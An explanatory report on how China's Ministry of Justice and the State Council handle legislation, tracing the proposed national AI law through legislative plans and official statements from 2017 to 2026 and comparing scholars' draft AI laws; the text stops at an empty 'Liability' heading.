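# China's Ministry of Justice and the drafting of a national AI law

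## How a Chinese law is made and what the Ministry of Justice does

China has no single national law on artificial intelligence (AI). The State Council, the country's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its agenda in 2023. Its 2026 plan promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). Comprehensive legislation here means one national law with general rules for AI, rather than separate rules for particular uses such as recommendation algorithms. The Ministry of Justice manages the cabinet's lawmaking, so any government bill on AI has to pass through it. Much of that work happens out of public view, so outsiders have to judge a bill's progress from the few documents and events that each step produces.

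### Three levels of rules

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks national rules in three levels. Laws rank highest. The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, passes the "basic" laws on crime, civil matters and state institutions, and its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, passes most of the others. Administrative regulations, which the State Council makes, rank second. Except in some defence matters, a document is an administrative regulation only if the Premier has signed a State Council order issuing it, according to *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025) by NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature. Departmental rules, which single ministries and agencies issue, rank lowest.

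The rank of a legal text limits what it can contain. Only a law can define crimes and punishments, take away personal freedom or settle the basic civil system. A departmental rule has to carry out some higher text, and without one a ministry may not cut people's rights, add to their duties or enlarge its own powers. An agency that regulates AI by departmental rule, as the Cyberspace Administration of China has done, therefore always needs a higher text to carry out. When a matter belongs to two or more ministries, they must issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation.

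### The 2018 merger

Until 2018 the Legislative Affairs Office, a separate body under the State Council, planned and reviewed the cabinet's legislation. That March, State Councilor Wang Yong presented the NPC with a plan to abolish the office and move its duties to the Ministry of Justice, according to Xinhua's *State Council to abolish legislative affairs office* (2018). The enlarged ministry would draft laws and regulations and coordinate legislative work, as well as run prisons and supervise drug rehabilitation. NPC Observer's *A Guide to 2018 State Council Institutional Reforms* (2018) dates the plan's approval to 17 March. A parallel reform created a Communist Party commission on law-based governance, whose administrative office was placed in the same ministry, according to Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

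The American law firm WilmerHale described efficiency as a main aim of the overall reorganisation, which left the State Council with 26 ministries and commissions. Its client alert, *Chinese Government Reorganization* (2018), criticised this merger, saying that the State Council would lose some of its ability to oversee and review its ministries and that the change probably reflected the Premier's reduced stature.

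The firm was making a prediction, since it wrote within days of the announcement. On paper, the ministry inherited the old office's full review power. It took the office's place in the procedural rules and reviews drafts on the State Council's behalf. But the reviewer is now one of 26 ministries and judges the drafts of the others, whereas the old reviewer was an office of the cabinet. The Party commission's office may restore some of the reviewer's lost distance from the other ministries, because it gives the Ministry of Justice a second line of authority outside the cabinet.

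### Planner, reviewer, drafter

The ministry's website lists its duties as overall planning of legislative work, drafting or organising the drafting of laws and regulations, and coordination, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). In practice, the ministry has three separate roles. It plans legislation by collecting proposals, drawing up the State Council's yearly legislative work plan and pressing other ministries to keep to it. It reviews and reworks the drafts those ministries write. It also drafts legislation itself. A justice official can discuss a bill in any of these roles, so a public remark is poor evidence that the ministry is writing the bill.

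The Ministry of Justice usually does not draft the bills that go to the legislature. Of the 14 bills that the 2026 plan schedules for submission, it drafts one, an amendment to the Lawyers Law. It also drafts six of the 24 administrative regulations, alone or jointly. Vice-Minister Wu Zeng told a press conference in May 2026 that over the previous five years the ministry had also led the drafting of the Arbitration Law and State Council provisions on supply chain security, among others.

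Ji (2026), in *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, reported Wu's totals for 2021 to 2025. The State Council sent 60 bills to the Standing Committee, an average of 12 a year, and made or revised 165 administrative regulations. The 2026 plan lists 14 bills for submission and 28 as preparatory items, which it does not commit to submitting that year. At the 2021 to 2025 pace, submitting all 42 would take three and a half years. The ministry had finished reviewing 37 legislative projects for the year by 16 September 2026, according to Vice-Minister Li Mingzheng in The Beijing News' *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目* (2026).

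### The steps of a government bill

The Legislation Law governs the legislature's part of the process. The main text for the cabinet's part is the State Council's *行政法规制定程序条例* (2017), which sets out how to make administrative regulations and also applies, so far as it fits, to bills that the State Council prepares for the legislature. A revised version with 48 articles took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026). The changes that officials have described tighten the steps in the 2017 text without changing their order.

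The Legislation Law places all lawmaking under the Party's leadership. Under the 2017 rules, the Ministry of Justice drew up the yearly legislative plan, and both the Party's Central Committee and the State Council had to approve it before publication. Drafts that made major changes to economic or social policy also had to go to the Party's central leadership. These discussions are not public. Outsiders see only a line in the published notice, such as the one in the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025) recording the Central Committee's approval.

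The NPC Standing Committee has its own yearly and five-year legislative plans, and the State Council has to coordinate its plan with them. The Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) was approved in principle in December 2025 and amended in April 2026. It became public only on 11 May, when both bodies released their plans, as Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported.

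A bill can sit in these plans for years. At least nine laws listed as preparatory items alongside the AI law in the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023) were still preparatory in 2026, including the Telecommunications Law and the Pharmacist Law. The plans are not binding, so even promotion to the submission list does not guarantee that a bill will be submitted on time. The 2023 plan scheduled the Social Assistance Law for submission that year, but the State Council sent it to the Standing Committee only in June 2025 (NPC Observer, 2025). A bill could also move forward without having been listed by name, because the 2026 plan leaves room for other projects that the Central Committee or the State Council may assign.

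The Ministry of Justice has tried to make the plans more reliable. Its June 2025 draft of the new procedural rules would have allowed a regulation into the yearly plan only if the drafting ministry had already submitted a full text and no major disagreement remained. A ministry official who explained the final version in a *People's Daily* interview by Zhang (2026) spoke more loosely of "front-end assessment mechanisms" and of ranking projects by maturity and urgency.

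**Drafting.** The plan names a drafting unit for each item on the submission list, meaning the ministry or agency responsible for the text. The 2026 plan names none for preparatory items. The drafting unit must consult widely and, unless the State Council decides otherwise, publish its draft for comment, generally for at least 30 days. It must also negotiate with every other ministry whose duties the draft touches. If the draft reassigns powers between ministries or needs money or tax breaks, the staffing, finance or tax authorities must consent. Joint drafters must agree among themselves before submitting a draft, and the heads of all of them must sign it. Any of these parties can delay a bill for a long time, and no one is required to announce the delay.

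The visible sign of progress at this stage is a comment draft, which shows that a ministry has a text but gives little indication of when the State Council will send it on. The police ministry published a draft revision of the People's Police Law for comment in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China seeks public feedback on draft revision to police law* (2026). The transport ministry has published a comment draft amending the Highway Law, with an explanation in its *关于《中华人民共和国公路法（修正草案征求意见稿）》的起草说明*. Both bills are still only preparatory items in the 2026 plan.

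**Review by the Ministry of Justice.** The drafting unit then submits a "draft for review". The Ministry of Justice checks it against Party policy, the constitution and existing rules, and circulates it to other ministries, local governments and experts. Ministries and local governments must reply in writing, with an official seal. If ministries disagree over the main arrangements or over who gets which powers, the Ministry of Justice tries to get them to agree. If that fails, it refers the dispute to the State Council's leaders. NPC Observer describes this stage as, in effect, another round of revision.

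A bill can stall at this stage with less public notice than at any other. Under the State Council's 2017 rules, the ministry could postpone or return a draft if conditions were not ripe or had changed greatly, if ministries were still in serious dispute and the drafter lacked the necessary consents, or if the drafter had skipped public consultation. The rules set no deadline for the review. The ministry may publish the draft for a second round of comments but does not have to, so a bill can spend years under review without any public sign of progress. The 2026 revision adds a faster procedure for regulations that are urgent, narrow and free of major dispute, but a general law that affects many ministries is unlikely to qualify.

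**State Council approval.** When the Ministry of Justice considers a draft ready, its head proposes it for a State Council executive meeting, the regular cabinet meeting that the Premier chairs. State media publish a summary the same day, which is usually the first firm public evidence that a bill has cleared the ministries. An administrative regulation then needs little more than the Premier's signature, which typically follows a few weeks later, while a bill goes on to the Standing Committee.

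**Readings in the Standing Committee.** The Council of Chairpersons, which sets the Standing Committee's agenda, decides whether to take up the bill. It can first refer the bill to a specialist committee, or advise the State Council to fix major problems before submitting it. Once on the agenda, a bill normally goes through three readings, each at a different meeting. The sponsor explains the bill at the first reading. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee revises the bill between readings and reports on its changes at the second and third. Two readings are enough where the parties broadly agree, and one may be enough for a narrow bill, an amendment with broad agreement, or an emergency.

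The process is far more open from this point. The Legislation Law requires the draft to be published after the meeting and open for comment for at least 30 days, unless the Council of Chairpersons decides otherwise. The State Council may still withdraw a bill before the vote, and the Council of Chairpersons may end deliberation if wide disagreement has delayed it for two years.

**Promulgation.** A bill passes if a majority of all Standing Committee members, not just those present, vote for it. The President then signs an order setting the law's effective date, and the Standing Committee publishes the text in its gazette. If the law calls for supporting regulations, the responsible bodies normally have a year from the effective date to issue them, so some of the law's substance may come later.

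### An example: the Road Traffic Safety Law

The current Road Traffic Safety Law took effect in 2004. The legislature made only limited amendments to it in 2007, 2011 and 2021, according to China Daily's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). Work on a full revision goes back at least to November 2015, when the old Legislative Affairs Office released proposed changes for public comment. By October 2020 the revision was in the Standing Committee's plans, according to the NPC Judicial and Supervisory Affairs Committee's *全国人民代表大会监察和司法委员会关于第十三届全国人民代表大会第三次会议主席团交付审议的代表提出的议案审议结果的报告* (2020), and deputies had filed six motions asking for it that year.

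A second comment draft followed in 2021. According to the Chinese government's *关于起草《道路交通安全法（修订建议稿）》的说明* (2021), it amended 84 articles, added 39 and deleted one. The additions included requirements for testing and driving automated vehicles on public roads. The explanation also gave the 2018 reorganisation as a reason for revising the law, since it had merged several of the agencies involved or changed their duties. Two years later the bill was still only a preparatory item in the State Council's plan.

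The road traffic safety bill then moved quickly. The plan released on 11 May 2026 scheduled it for submission and named the Ministry of Public Security as the drafting unit. On 27 May Yang Weilin, a vice-minister of that ministry, said that legislation on road traffic safety and on police conduct was "being refined", as Cao (2026) reported. Fifteen days later the State Council approved the traffic bill in principle and sent it to the legislature, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). The People's Police Law, which Yang had described with the same phrase, was at that point still a preparatory item with no date.

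On 18 August the Council of Chairpersons put the traffic bill on the agenda for the session that opened a week later. Justice Minister He Rong presented it on the State Council's behalf on 25 August (Zhang 2026, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*). The police had written the bill, and the minister's staff had reviewed it. The draft is now public, and Newly Possible has an unofficial English version, *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*.

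The bill reached its first reading nearly eleven years after its first public consultation, but only three and a half months after the 2026 plan. NPC Observer expects it to pass after three readings (*NPCSC Session Watch*, 2026). A bill can also wait years after entering a plan. The revision of the law on minor public order offences, also a police ministry bill, was a backup item in the Standing Committee's plans for 2018 and 2019 and appeared in every yearly plan after that until it passed in June 2025 (NPC Observer, *Public Security Administration Punishments Law of the People's Republic of China*).

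## The AI law in the legislative plans, 2017 to 2026

A plan's entry for a bill may be only a few characters long. Readers can judge how much it commits the government to by checking whether it names the law, whether it lists the law for submission or only as a preparatory item, whether it gives a drafting unit, and which verb it uses.

The wording matters because a "draft AI law" can only be a bill for the legislature, whereas "legislation on AI" could also result in an administrative regulation. Even a place on the submission list is only a target, and five of the 16 bills on the State Council's 2025 list reappear on the 2026 list.

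The verbs in the plans range in strength from "research" (研究) through "advance" (推进) to "submit for deliberation" (提请审议). Submission is the only one of these that anyone can check at the end of the year. The strength of "accelerate" (加快) depends on the word after it, since a promise to speed up research is weaker than one to speed up legislation.

The table applies these questions to the main documents and statements. None of them gives a drafting unit.

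| Date | Document or speaker | Wording on AI | Law named? | Place in the lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council AI development plan | initial system of AI "laws and regulations" (法律法规) by 2025 | No | Not a legislative plan |
| 6 June 2023 | State Council plan | "draft AI law" (人工智能法草案) | Yes | Preparatory |
| 9 May 2024 | State Council plan | "draft AI law" | Yes | Preparatory |
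| 14 May 2025 | State Council plan | "advance" legislative work on AI's healthy development (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作) | No | Neither list |
| 9 March 2026 | Standing Committee work report | "strengthen" legislative research on AI and other fields | No | Speech |
| 12 March 2026 | He Rong, Minister of Justice | "accelerate research" on AI legislation | No | Speech |
| 11 May 2026 | State Council plan | "accelerate" comprehensive legislation (加快推进……综合性立法) | No | Neither list |
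| 11 May 2026 | NPC Standing Committee plan | "step up" research and drafting (抓紧开展调研和起草工作) | No | Preparatory topic |
| 27 May 2026 | Wu Zeng, Vice-Minister of Justice | "speed up researching and advancing" comprehensive legislation | No | Speech |
| 31 July 2026 | Jiang Yi, economic planning ministry | speed up the legislative process of the "AI law" (人工智能法) | Yes | Speech |
| 3 November 2026 | Wang Ruomeng, economic planning ministry | speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation (基础性综合性立法) | No | Speech |

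### From a target to a named bill, 2017 to 2024

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 is a strategy for research and industry, but it set the first dates for AI law. China was to have initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas of AI by 2020. It was to have an initial system of AI laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies by 2025, and a more complete one by 2030.

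None of the three targets mentions a comprehensive AI law. Narrower laws and regulations could meet the 2025 target, so the government had not necessarily missed it just because there was no comprehensive law by the end of that year.

The single AI law appeared six years later in the State Council's 2023 legislative plan, released on 6 June of that year (State Council, 2023). The plan's annex lists 17 bills for submission and 34 preparatory bills, with the draft AI law 25th among the preparatory bills.

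The entry's Chinese wording is 预备提请, "prepare to submit", which sets no date, but some of the press read it as a deadline. Two days after the release, Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the draft would go to the Standing Committee that year.

Bills with a preparatory listing could still advance. By spring 2026 at least seven of the other 33 had become law, including the National Parks Law and revisions of the Foreign Trade Law and the Fisheries Law. The Standing Committee had begun deliberating at least six more, according to its chairman's annual report (Zhao (2026), in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*). Many of the bills that advanced can be traced through the plans. By 2025 ten of the 33, including the road traffic bill, were on the State Council's submission list, each with a drafting unit.

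The legislature did not adopt the AI law as a project of its own. On 7 September 2023 the Standing Committee released its plan for the five-year term that ends in 2028. The plan sorts projects into three categories by priority or ripeness, with 79 in the first and 51 in the second, according to NPC Observer (2023). None of these is an AI law, and the plan mentions AI's healthy development only in general terms. The omission matters more than one from a yearly plan would, because the Party's central leadership has to approve the five-year plan. A bill before 2028 is still possible, since the Standing Committee said in its 2026 plan that it would adjust its plans to add new projects as needed.

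The State Council's plan of 9 May 2024 listed 21 bills for submission and again included the draft AI law among those in preparation (Wininger, 2024, *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*). The newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) predicted that July that China would not enact the law for at least another two to three years, and more than two years have since passed without a bill.

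### The 2025 plan drops the name

The State Council's 2025 plan, dated 4 May and released on 14 May, calls in a single sentence for advancing legislative work on the healthy development of AI. The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, after the bills and regulations in that field. The annex lists 16 bills for submission and 25 as preparatory, and none of them is about AI.

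Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) concluded that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". On paper it moved down, because the entry no longer named the law or appeared on the preparatory list, and the only addition was a vague verb. Work could still continue, since under the plan ministries were to keep studying projects that were under research but not listed.

In the same plan, the State Council also promised to "advance outward investment legislation" (推进对外投资立法), again with no matching item in the annex. A year later, the 2026 plan scheduled State Council regulations on outward investment and named the Ministry of Justice, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning ministry) and the Ministry of Commerce as drafters. A project mentioned in the plan but not listed in its annex can therefore be scheduled within a year, though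 in this case it was scheduled as an administrative regulation. The word "legislation" could refer to either a law or administrative regulations, as it could for AI.

### The two plans of May 2026

In the introduction to its 2026 plan, the State Council promises to "accelerate" comprehensive AI legislation. Chen (2026) gives the Chinese text in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, an article in the newspaper Legal Daily. The verb is stronger than in the 2025 plan, and the word "comprehensive" is new. That word brings back the idea of general rules for AI, though not the title "AI law".

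The comprehensive AI law promised in the introduction has no counterpart in the annex, which lists AI neither among the bills for submission nor among the preparatory ones. The same passage of the introduction also promises better rules on important uses of AI and on what it calls the common elements of AI, such as data, computing power, algorithms and supply chain security. Parts of this second promise do have counterparts in the annex. For example, the Ministry of Justice and the China Law Society are drafters of the supply chain security regulations, and a regulation on graded protection for network security is in preparation.

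The plan's allowance for unlisted projects offers a way round this. In 2026 the State Council widened the allowance to cover urgent projects that "develop new productive forces". This is the Party's term for growth driven by advanced technology, and Chen's article applies it to AI. The Standing Committee's plan has a similar clause, but neither clause mentions AI.

The Standing Committee's plan gives AI a slightly better place. It lists 15 bills for continued deliberation, 19 for a first reading and a paragraph of preparatory projects. That paragraph names 22 laws and four topics: the fiscal and tax system, support for agriculture, cyberbullying and the healthy development of AI. "Relevant parties" are to step up research and drafting on them, and the Standing Committee will arrange deliberation "depending on the circumstances". It is the only 2026 document to mention drafting, but it gives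 no title or date for an AI law and doesn't name the drafters.

The Standing Committee's plan lists AI but the cabinet's does not, which is odd because the cabinet is usually the more optimistic of the two bodies. It lists five bills for submission in 2026, including the amendments to the Lawyers Law and the Customs Law, that the Standing Committee treats only as preparatory. The cabinet may not have wanted to list an AI bill whose form or drafter it had not settled, but no official has said so. Xinhua's English summary of the two plans did not mention AI.

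### What officials said in 2026

NPC delegates kept proposing an AI law, but the legislature's committees offered no meaningful update on it in their reports for 2025, according to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*. On 9 March 2026, the NPC Standing Committee promised in its work report to strengthen legislative research on AI and other fields (Global Times, 2026). Three days later, Justice Minister He Rong said that China would accelerate research on AI legislation.

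He Rong also promised that day, according to Xinhua, that China would introduce regulations on airspace management in 2026. Two months later, the State Council's plan listed those regulations only as preparatory, which is a reason not to read too much into the wording of a minister's promises.

Vice-Minister Wu Zeng spoke on 27 May, after the plan came out. The plan had promised to accelerate the legislation itself, but Wu restored the word "research" to the phrase. Wu was firmer about projects on the submission or regulation lists. In Ji's report, the ministry would "make" the regulations on a unified national market and "amend" the Customs Law. The choice of verb seems deliberate, and it put AI among the less settled projects.

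The NDRC then became the most prominent official body speaking about the law. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the commission would speed up the AI law's legislative process, according to Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). The old name reappeared here, but only in a news agency's paraphrase, where it may be shorthand. Jiang mentioned the law at the end of a list of plans for AI research, testing centres and start-ups.

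On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, described two lines of work, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). One is "basic, comprehensive" legislation, which would set the main framework of China's AI rules. The other covers data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, together with safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

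The word "basic" was an addition to the wording in the May plan. It suggests a general statute that other rules would build on, and it fits a law better than a regulation. It does not settle whether the NPC itself, which passes "basic" laws in the constitutional sense, would handle the bill. Wang gave no date for a draft. Caixin noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI. As of early December 2026, Wang's remarks are the latest known official statement on the project.

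The main change in the official statements came between March and May, when officials went from promising research to promising legislation. They have mostly repeated that promise since, so the statements do not show steady progress toward a law. Officials have consistently described the work as speeding up, which suggests that the government has not abandoned the law. But the wording would be the same whether drafting was well advanced or had barely begun.

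### Cyberbullying: the same sentence, a faster result

Cyberbullying is a useful comparison because it started 2026 in almost the same position as AI. The Standing Committee listed it alongside AI as a preparatory topic, with the same unnamed "relevant parties", and neither appeared in the State Council's lists of bills.

On 29 July, eleven weeks after the plans came out, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft law on cyberbullying and invited comments until 28 August. The draft, as summarised in AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026), would require platforms to verify users' identities and to trace, remove and report bullying content that people make or spread with AI. Fines could reach 10 million yuan, and the authorities could close a service or revoke its licence. The law would also apply to people and organisations abroad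 that target China.

The draft is at the comment stage, and the State Council has yet to send a bill to the legislature. But the draft has a title, a full text and an agency behind it, while the AI law officially has none of these. The draft shows that a project can produce a text without being on the cabinet's lists, so the AI law's absence from them is weak evidence that no one is writing it. It also shows that the public may see a text within months once an agency is ready to defend it.

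A comprehensive AI law is harder to make than a cyberbullying law, so the comparison between them is limited. An AI law would affect the work of many ministries and need their agreement, whereas a cyberbullying law deals with one kind of harm and mostly with online platforms, which the internet regulator already supervises.

### Who is writing the law?

No published plan lists a drafting unit for the AI law. The State Council included the law as a preparatory item in 2023 and 2024, but it does not publish drafting units for preparatory items. It has not listed the law since 2025.

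The Ministry of Science and Technology has the longest connection with the subject. It housed the office that coordinated the 2017 development plan, so it had a part in carrying out that plan's legal targets. That role does not show that the ministry drafted an AI law in 2023 or is drafting one now. The State Council's 2023 legislative plan lists the ministry as the drafter of one law, a revision of the law on popularising science, and lists no drafter for the AI law.

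The legislature's own staff may also be drafting the law. In July 2024 Wang Hongyu, who headed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, gave a speech on the principles of a future AI law. Geopolitechs described the commission as the "top lawmaking body responsible for drafting it". The State Council's plan of May 2024 suggests a ministry instead, because a bill that the cabinet is preparing to submit would normally come from one. The Standing Committee's phrase in 2026, "relevant parties", could cover a ministry, a body of the legislature or several of them together.

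The Ministry of Justice could also draft the law. In its 2025 plan, the State Council told the ministry to organise drafting, where necessary, for major and urgent projects to which the Party's central leadership attaches great importance. The ministry also has recent experience of writing texts that cut across ministries. In the 2026 plan, it shares the drafting of two regulations with the NDRC, one on outward investment and one on the unified national market. The two bodies could draft an AI law together in the same way, and both have spoken publicly about the law. This is a guess, since no official document assigns them the drafting.

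The NDRC's press conferences do not establish who is drafting the AI law. An official may speak about a bill because it affects the ministry's policies, or because the ministry is one of many that the drafters consult. The Beijing News reported that Yang Xiangbin, the head of the Ministry of Justice's bureau for public legal services, also called for progress on AI legislation at a seminar on international commercial law in the autumn of 2026. That bureau deals with services such as arbitration and lawyers, and the remark does not indicate that it is drafting an AI law.

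## What the scholars' drafts would put in the law

No government body has published a draft of the AI law. The fullest evidence of what one might contain comes from scholars' drafts, which are complete bills written by academics, with no legal force. Three of them matter most here.

### Who wrote the drafts

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, released version 1.0 of its "model law" on 16 August 2023, ten weeks after the State Council first listed an AI law. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's office for internet and information law, led the team that drafted it as part of a research project on AI ethics review. The team offered the text as a reference for legislative work, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), in which five commentators assessed it for a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

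Version 1.1 followed on 7 September 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0 came out in April 2024. Its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that they included government advisers on AI legislation. The advisers' involvement is the closest documented link between any of the three drafts and the official process, but it does not mean that the government asked for the text.

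A separate team of seven published its draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), on 16 March 2024. The drafters worked at six universities and a research institute under the industry ministry. Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, is listed first. Six of the seven later joined Zhou Hui in a journal forum, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), whose editors noted that the aims, structure and rules of an AI law were still widely disputed.

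The newest proposal comes from Zhejiang University, whose law school and three legal research institutes issued it jointly, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). The team cut it from 174 articles to 99 over five revisions in about half a year, Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) reported. Its reported aims mainly concern training data, liability and the cost of compliance.

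No known document shows that a ministry or the legislature commissioned any of the three drafts. People still mistake them for government drafts, and some published descriptions make that easy to do. Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft)* credits the CASS text to the country in its headline. The English translation of the 2024 draft is subtitled "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", which sounds as if a government were consulting academics, but the Chinese (学者建议稿) means a draft that scholars propose. AGORA's database entry, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), lists the text as "proposed" and not enacted, but that line doesn't say who proposed it. An official draft released for comment names the public body responsible for it and usually gives a deadline for comments,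 as the cyberbullying draft did.

Even a draft that the government requests may contribute little to the final law. A government office asked a team including the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua to work on data privacy, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The project then stalled for years, and DigiChina found little of the draft's text in the Personal Information Protection Law that took effect in 2021.

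### What counts as AI and who is covered

Article 71 of version 1.0 of the model law, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), defines AI as automated systems that run with some autonomy, serve particular goals and can influence a physical or virtual environment. The definition includes the data, the models and the devices that contain them. Article 94 of the 2024 draft instead covers technology that uses computers to simulate intelligent human behaviour, and it specifically mentions content generation.

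Both definitions are broad, which helps a law keep up with new technology but also brings in ordinary software such as a shop's recommendation tool. The burden on providers of such software is heavier under the model law, because Article 44 requires every provider outside the permit system to file with the regulator. The 2024 draft reserves its heaviest duties for a smaller class of "critical AI", though Article 42 still requires every developer and provider to assess security risks before launch.

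Both teams divide the people involved into developers, providers and users. Qiheng Chen, one of the forum's commentators, thought this improved on China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which treat both the maker of a model and a company selling a product built on it as service providers. But the model law's Chinese text defines developers too narrowly, as those who do only research and development. Under a literal reading, a company that trains a model and also offers it to the public is a provider, so it escapes the duties that apply only to developers.

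Each draft also covers conduct abroad that affects China's security, public interests or citizens' rights. Article 41 of the model law would require foreign developers and providers to appoint a representative in China.

### One regulator or several

Article 12 of the model law puts a National AI Office in charge of developing and managing AI. The 2024 draft leaves existing departments to supervise AI in their own fields (Article 59) and adds a mechanism to coordinate them (Article 58).

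A single office would give companies one authority to deal with. It is also meant to address what Chinese writers call "nine dragons governing water", where several agencies claim authority over the same subject. Mingli Shi, another commentator in the forum, doubted that creating an office would be enough. The privacy law already makes the Cyberspace Administration of China responsible for coordination, yet the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and others still share the work. Shi argued that an AI office would need its own powers to investigate and enforce, and that the AI law would have to limit the powers of the existing agencies.

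Those agencies and the staffing authorities would have a say in any such bill. The office would also have two jobs that can conflict, since a body responsible for the industry's growth may be reluctant to refuse a leading company a permit.

The 2024 draft avoids most of this dispute. A health regulator also knows more about hospitals than a new AI office would. But the draft does not settle who supervises a general-purpose model used in every field, and Article 59 does not name a single department. *人工智能立法* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) lists unclear regulators among five problems in China's AI legislation, and this draft would leave that problem largely unsolved.

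### Permits or graded duties

The model law requires a company to get a permit before it develops or provides any product or service on a "negative list" (Article 24), while a provider of anything else files its details within ten working days of launch. Only a legal person established in China and headed by a Chinese citizen can get a permit, and it must have safety staff, ethics review and emergency plans (Article 25). The office has 45 days to decide, which can be extended by ten (Article 27). The company has to apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risk (Article 29).

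Permits let the state stop a dangerous system before anyone uses it. A short, clear list would also reassure everyone not on it, and Wang Jun, one of the drafters, argued that clear duties improve the business environment. But the list is not in the law. The office would lead the writing and updating of it, guided by AI's economic and social importance and by the harm that could follow if someone attacked, altered or misused the system. The harm test suits cyberattacks better than it suits a system that gives bad answers while working normally.

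Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which produced the English translation, called the text "hazy" on how the office would draw up the list. Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold the technology back. Version 2.0 kept both the negative list and filing, according to MLex.

The 2024 draft goes some way towards meeting the criticism by putting its categories in the law. Article 50 defines critical AI as:

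- AI in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use
- other cases that laws or administrative regulations specify

Critical AI needs a licence only if another law or administrative regulation requires one (Article 49). Its providers must register (Article 53), and its developers and providers must assess security risks every year (Article 54) and prepare for emergencies (Article 56). A company could improve a model without waiting for approval, but regulators might learn of a danger only after release.

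Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer who also wrote for the forum, warned that under either approach, an AI law could duplicate the filings and security assessments that other rules already require of companies. Scholars told Caixin that the Zhejiang proposal responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Sun Xiaoxia, whom Red Star News interviewed about the proposal, attributed AI's risks to a poor match between a system's capability, its intelligence and its task, and did not see restriction alone as the answer. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, makes the same argument and warns that a law based only on a list of risks would overlook differences between technologies and uses.

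### The most capable models

Article 43 of the model law requires foundation model developers to manage risks, control their data and models, set fair terms of use and help the companies that build on their models. They must also cut off customers who seriously break the law, publish a yearly social responsibility report and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development.

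These duties make the developer a gatekeeper, which makes sense if hundreds of products depend on one model. But the model law does not define a foundation model, so a small laboratory could need the same outside supervisors as a large company. The 2024 draft would spare the laboratory by setting a size threshold, but it leaves the number blank. A number written into the law would soon be out of date. Regulators could keep it current if they set it themselves, but companies then could not tell from the law whether they are covered.

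Article 77 of the 2024 draft adds duties for "general AI", meaning AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in many fields. Developers would have to use value alignment (technical methods for making a system act on human values) and report regular safety assessments. Many current chatbots could meet that definition, so the article may cover far more than the superhuman systems its English heading, "AGI", suggests.

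### Training data and copyright

Article 24 of the 2024 draft would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment. The use must differ from the work's original purpose and must not disrupt the work's normal use or unreasonably harm the owner. The developer must also mark the source conspicuously. Version 1.0 of the model law has no such exception and only requires developers to respect intellectual property (Article 14).

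Without an exception for model training, developers have to rely on the Copyright Law, which has no clause on it. The 2023 generative AI rules forbid infringement, but courts can use them only to support their reasoning because they are departmental rules, as the lawyer Zeng Lin explained in 检察日报's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026). Zhi Zhenfeng, a CASS legal scholar, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that rules on data, algorithms and computing power, including the lawful use of training data, were the scarcest and that their absence constrained the industry most.

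Creators have a strong case against the exception. An illustrator whose pictures train an image generator may have to compete with it for work, and would be paid only if they proved "unreasonable" harm. Developers would also struggle to comply with the draft, because a model trained on millions of works cannot easily display a source for each.

Hangzhou's economic planners have drafted a more cautious city regulation. It would "appropriately" widen the fair use of training data while protecting lawful rights, according to 黄 (2026) in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见*. A city regulation ranks below national law, so it could not create a new exception to the Copyright Law.

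### Liability

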